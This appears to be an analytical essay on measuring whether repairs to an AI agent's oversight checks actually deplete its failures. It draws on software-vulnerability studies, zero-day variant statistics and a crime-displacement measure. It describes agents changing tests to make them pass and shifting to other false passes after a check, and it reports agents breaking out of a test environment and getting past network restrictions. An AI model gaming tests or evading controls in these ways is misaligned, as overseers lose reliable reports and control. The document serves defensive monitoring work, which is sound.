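Suppose a billing agent and a research agent each fail once in 1,000 sessions. The billing agent has 10 kinds of failure, each of which occurs once in 10,000 sessions. The research agent has 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in ten million. If the overseer fixes 10 kinds of failure in each agent and nothing else changes, the billing agent stops failing, while the research agent's failure rate falls only from 0.1 percent to 0.0999 percent.

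The two failure rates are identical before the repairs, but the billing agent's failures repeat. In 100,000 sessions, each agent fails about 100 times. The billing agent shows each of its ten kinds about ten times, while the research agent's 100 failures are more likely than not to be all different. Even ten failures are usually enough to tell the agents apart. The chance that all ten differ is about 1 in 2,800 for the billing agent and 99.5 percent for the research agent. (Good–Turing uses the same information when it counts the kinds that appeared once.)

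The overseer can lose this evidence if she fixes each kind of failure as soon as it appears, because that kind can't then happen again. She should therefore keep logging the attempts that her new checks block and count them as repeats.

If she does repair every kind at its first appearance, the average share of the original failures that remains after n sessions is

share remaining = e^(−np)

where p is the chance of each kind per session. Half of the billing agent's failures are gone after about 6,900 sessions. The research agent needs 6.9 million sessions and 5,000 repairs to get that far.

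Most real agents probably have a mixture of common and rare kinds of failure. If ten common kinds cause half of the failures and 10,000 rare kinds cause the other half, the first ten repairs may well cut the failure rate by half. The next ten would remove only 0.1 percent of the remaining failures, so extending the early trend would greatly overestimate their effect.

Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument about road testing in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers drive a car until something surprises it, fix that problem, and keep driving. This works if a modest number of surprises cause most of the danger. If most of the danger comes from surprises that are each extremely rare, fixing them one at a time hardly changes the chance of meeting another.

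For an agent in training, a flat failure rate could mean that each repair worked but removed very few failures, or that each removed many and the agent replaced them with others (a displacement ratio near 1). Knowing how common the repaired failures were helps distinguish these cases. If a check stops a failure that made up 40 percent of the total and the total doesn't change, other failures have probably taken its place. If every repaired failure had occurred only once, we should expect a flat total even without displacement.

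### Whether repairs use up the flaws in software

Software security has much longer records than AI agents do. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tested whether finding flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find, using a US government index of published vulnerabilities as of May 2003. He took four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, each with between 39 and 111 known flaws, and counted the flaws found in each quarter after release. He fitted a straight line and a decay curve to the counts, and neither showed a significant decline for any program.

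He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline in the rate of discovery only for those from 1999. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws that he could date, the rate fell with age. He gives the half-life as about two and a half years in one passage and three and a half in another. But pooling exaggerates the decline, because a program released in 2001 cannot yet have a five-year-old flaw. Rescorla concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery. This doesn't show that the rate was constant, because a slow decline would be hard to detect in 39 flaws spread over three years.

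The index was also unreliable about when a flaw had entered a program. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the full code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years from May 1998 and found 140 reported vulnerabilities. Their analysis of depletion used only the 87 that were already present in the starting version, because flaws that arrived with new code could have hidden a decline in the old ones.

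People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the period (95 percent range 43 to 73) and 28 in the second half (18 to 38), and the ranges don't overlap. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models, and one fitted the data and predicted acceptably. In that model, the expected interval between reports grew from about 20 days to 42. It estimated that 67.6 percent of the original flaws had been found by the end of the period, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

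So repairs did seem to deplete the flaws, but slowly. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported had survived for more than two and a half years. An earlier analysis by Ozment had suggested a faster decline, but in a note he later added to Ozment (2005), *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, he tells readers to use the slower figures instead. Ozment and Schechter say that even these figures could make depletion look faster than it was, because they counted several flaws as one when an outside supplier fixed them in a single patch.

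In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 flaws, and added 1,630 from nine years of the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both programs. It fluctuated in newly written code, so the improvement came from repairing old code, not from writing safer code. The latest versions look better than they are because many of their flaws are still undiscovered. A tenth of the OpenBSD flaws took more than seven years to fix.

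The overseer can likewise separate old failures from new ones. Giving the agent a new model, tool or job can introduce failures that her earlier repairs had no chance to prevent. She should start a new record at each change and keep tracking the old failures separately. Otherwise, if her repairs succeed but a new model is worse, the total could stay level and hide both effects.

None of these studies measured how hard people were looking for flaws. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was the quantity he was trying to explain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have been needed because there were more flaws, or their work may have raised the number of fixes. A falling count of flaws found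 may therefore mean that a program is running out of flaws, or only that people have moved on to another program.

### Flaws next to repaired flaws

A list of failures also shows how similar the new ones are to those already repaired. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), from Google's Project Zero security research team, covers zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. It reports that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already disclosed. WeLiveSecurity (2021) gives the count as six of 24 and quotes Maddie Stone as saying that for some of them attackers had needed to change only a line or two of code.

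The proportion was higher two years later. By 15 June 2022, Stone (2022) had counted 18 zero-days, at least nine of which were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. She judged that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the 18. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) counted 17 variants among the 41 zero-days of 2022, or 41 percent. More than a fifth of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had exploited in the previous two years.

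These figures are good evidence that a patch can stop one version of an attack and leave its cause in place. They don't measure the share of patches that fail this way, because the denominator is exploited flaws, not patches. If developers issued 2,000 patches and attackers found a way around 17, the failure rate would be under 1 percent, even though those 17 cases made up 41 percent of the attacks. Variants may also be over-represented among detected attacks, since an investigator who has seen one attack knows roughly what its variants look like.

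An agent's overseer can get both numbers by recording, for each repair, whether a variant appeared later and, for each new failure, whether it is a variant of an old one. If most new failures are variants, she should make her repairs broader, for example by removing access that several exploits depend on. If few are, broader repairs of old failures won't help much, and her agent is more like the research agent with its 10,000 kinds. As with kinds of failure, she needs to decide what counts as a variant before she looks at the cases.

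### What else changes the count

The number of failures on the overseer's list is a product of several things:

recorded failures = sessions × failures per session × share noticed × share reported

Suppose the agent ran 100,000 sessions last year and failed in 0.1 percent of them, and reviewers noticed 40 of the 100 failures. This year it ran 400,000 sessions and failed in 0.05 percent, and better monitoring let reviewers notice 120 of the 200 failures. If they reported every failure they noticed, the number of recorded failures tripled even though the failure rate per session halved.

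Dividing failures by sessions corrects for the increase in use (exposure) as long as sessions stay comparable. They often don't, because people give a more capable agent longer tasks and wider permissions. A session with 400 actions has more opportunities for failure than one with 40, so failures per action or per hour may be a fairer measure. A more capable agent may also find exploits that the old one would have missed, or hide its failures better so that a smaller share is noticed. Reporting can also change independently of the agent, for example when a company starts to publish incidents or merges related ones into one entry.

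Even professional counts change for such reasons. Stone's review of 2022 gave 69 zero-days for 2021, but *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave 106 for the same year. Two Google teams worked together on that review for the first time, which may explain part of the increase. The latest annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), lists 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The rise of 12 between 2024 and 2025 is smaller than the revision of 37 to the 2021 count. *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports Google's warning that its figures may change as past incidents come to light.

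AI has made the counts even harder to interpret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Software is unlikely to have become twice as flawed in seven months, and much of the increase probably comes from more searching. Exploited flaws also rose, to 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute most of that growth to flaws that attackers exploited after disclosure, possibly with the help of AI tools that turn a published patch into an attack. So the count of exploited flaws depends on how quickly users install patches as well as on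 how many flaws the software has.

The overseer can learn even less from the count when there are only a few incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test, and it strengthened its controls. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past network restrictions by a different route.

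The September incident shows that the controls did not block every route, but not whether the gap had become smaller. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many sessions the agents ran before and after the change, what access they had and how closely anyone was watching them. Even if these were the only incidents, one in each period, and exposure was equal, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the rate would run from a 78-fold fall to a 78-fold rise.

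### Comparing with failures the check should not affect

Criminologists have a similar problem when police start to patrol one district. Burglary may fall there because of the patrols or because it is falling across the whole city, and some burglars may have moved a few streets away. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a measure for this, the weighted displacement quotient. It compares the treated area (T) with a nearby area (N) to which crime might move, and divides both by the crime in a control area (C) that the patrols should not affect. With 0 for the period before the patrols and 1 for the period after,

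quotient = (N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) / (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

The quotient is meaningful only if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control, which makes the denominator negative. A positive quotient then means that crime also fell nearby, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, while a negative one means that crime rose nearby, or displacement. At −1 the rise cancels the whole improvement, and below −1 the patrols have increased crime overall.

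Applying the quotient to agents is only a proposal. The treated area would be the kind of failure that a new check targets, such as changing a test to make it pass. The nearby area would be other ways for the agent to get credit for the same tasks without doing them. The control would be failures unrelated to the check that come from the same agent and go to the same reviewers, such as misread dates in its scheduling work. In the following example, use of the agent doubles after the overseer adds the check.

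| Failures found by audit | Before | After | Before, relative to control | After, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tests (treated) | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Other false passes (nearby) | 50 | 130 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Misread dates (control) | 200 | 400 | 1 | 1 |

The check prevented about 100 test changes, even though the agent changed tests 100 times in both periods, because there would have been 200 in the second period if those failures had doubled along with use. Other false passes would have doubled to 100 but reached 130. The quotient is 0.075 / −0.25 = −0.3, so about 30 percent of the prevented failures came back in another form. The displacement ratio would also be 0.3 if she corrected its counts for the growth in use.

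Increased use, better detection and fuller reporting each cancel out of the quotient if they affect all three groups equally, but that condition can easily fail. A new monitor built to recognise false passes would raise the nearby count without affecting misread dates, which would look like displacement. A more capable model might misread fewer dates while getting better at finding exploits. The check itself may also affect the control. If the agent learns from the check to be more careful in general, misread dates become rarer too, and the quotient understates the benefit.

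Defining the nearby area is harder for an agent than for a city. A criminologist can draw it on a map, but the overseer has to guess which failures could replace the blocked one, and her count will miss any replacement she didn't think of. Google's zero-day figures show why this choice matters. Browser zero-days fell to eight in 2025, which Google called a historic low, while those in business software and equipment rose from 36 to 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero‑Day Attacks on Enterprise Software Reach Record High, Google Warns* (2026). Stone had already suggested in her review of 2022 that stronger browser defences could have pushed attackers elsewhere. But Google also thinks that attackers may have become better at hiding their browser attacks, and they may have targeted business software for its own sake.

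Small counts also make the quotient imprecise. If the counts in the table vary by chance as independent rare events do, the quotient of −0.3 has a standard error of about 0.24. The data would then be consistent with anything from no displacement to displacement of more than two thirds. An overseer with a few dozen failures a year would learn very little from the quotient.

### The cost of the next exploit

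Ozment and Schechter thought that the cost of finding a flaw might be a more valuable measure than the rate of reports, since a black market for undiscovered flaws had emerged. Schechter had earlier proposed open markets in which the price of a new flaw would approximate the labour needed to find one. But buyers at the time kept their prices secret, so the two researchers fell back on counting reports. Project Zero's analysis has a similar stated aim, to make zero-day attacks more costly and difficult (Stone, 2022, *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*).

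The overseer can log how many attempts, or how much computing time or money, her own attacker uses before it finds the next exploit, so she doesn't need a market. She can repeat this whenever she attacks her checks again after a repair. The result doesn't depend on how many customers use the agent or how many of them report failures, though someone still has to recognise a successful exploit.

In the example with two agents, if the attacker runs ordinary sessions until one fails, it needs about 1,000 sessions for either agent at the start. For the billing agent, that number rises to 2,000 after five repairs and 10,000 after nine, and after ten there are no failures left to find. For the research agent, ten repairs raise it from 1,000 to 1,001.

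The cost of finding an exploit also depends on the attacker. If a better model finds one for a tenth of the price, the checks may be as strong as before, but they now give less protection. The overseer therefore needs a fixed attacker to compare her checks over time, and the most capable attacker she can get to estimate their current strength. She should also compare the cost with the number of attempts in a training run, since an exploit that rarely works can still earn reward over enough attempts.
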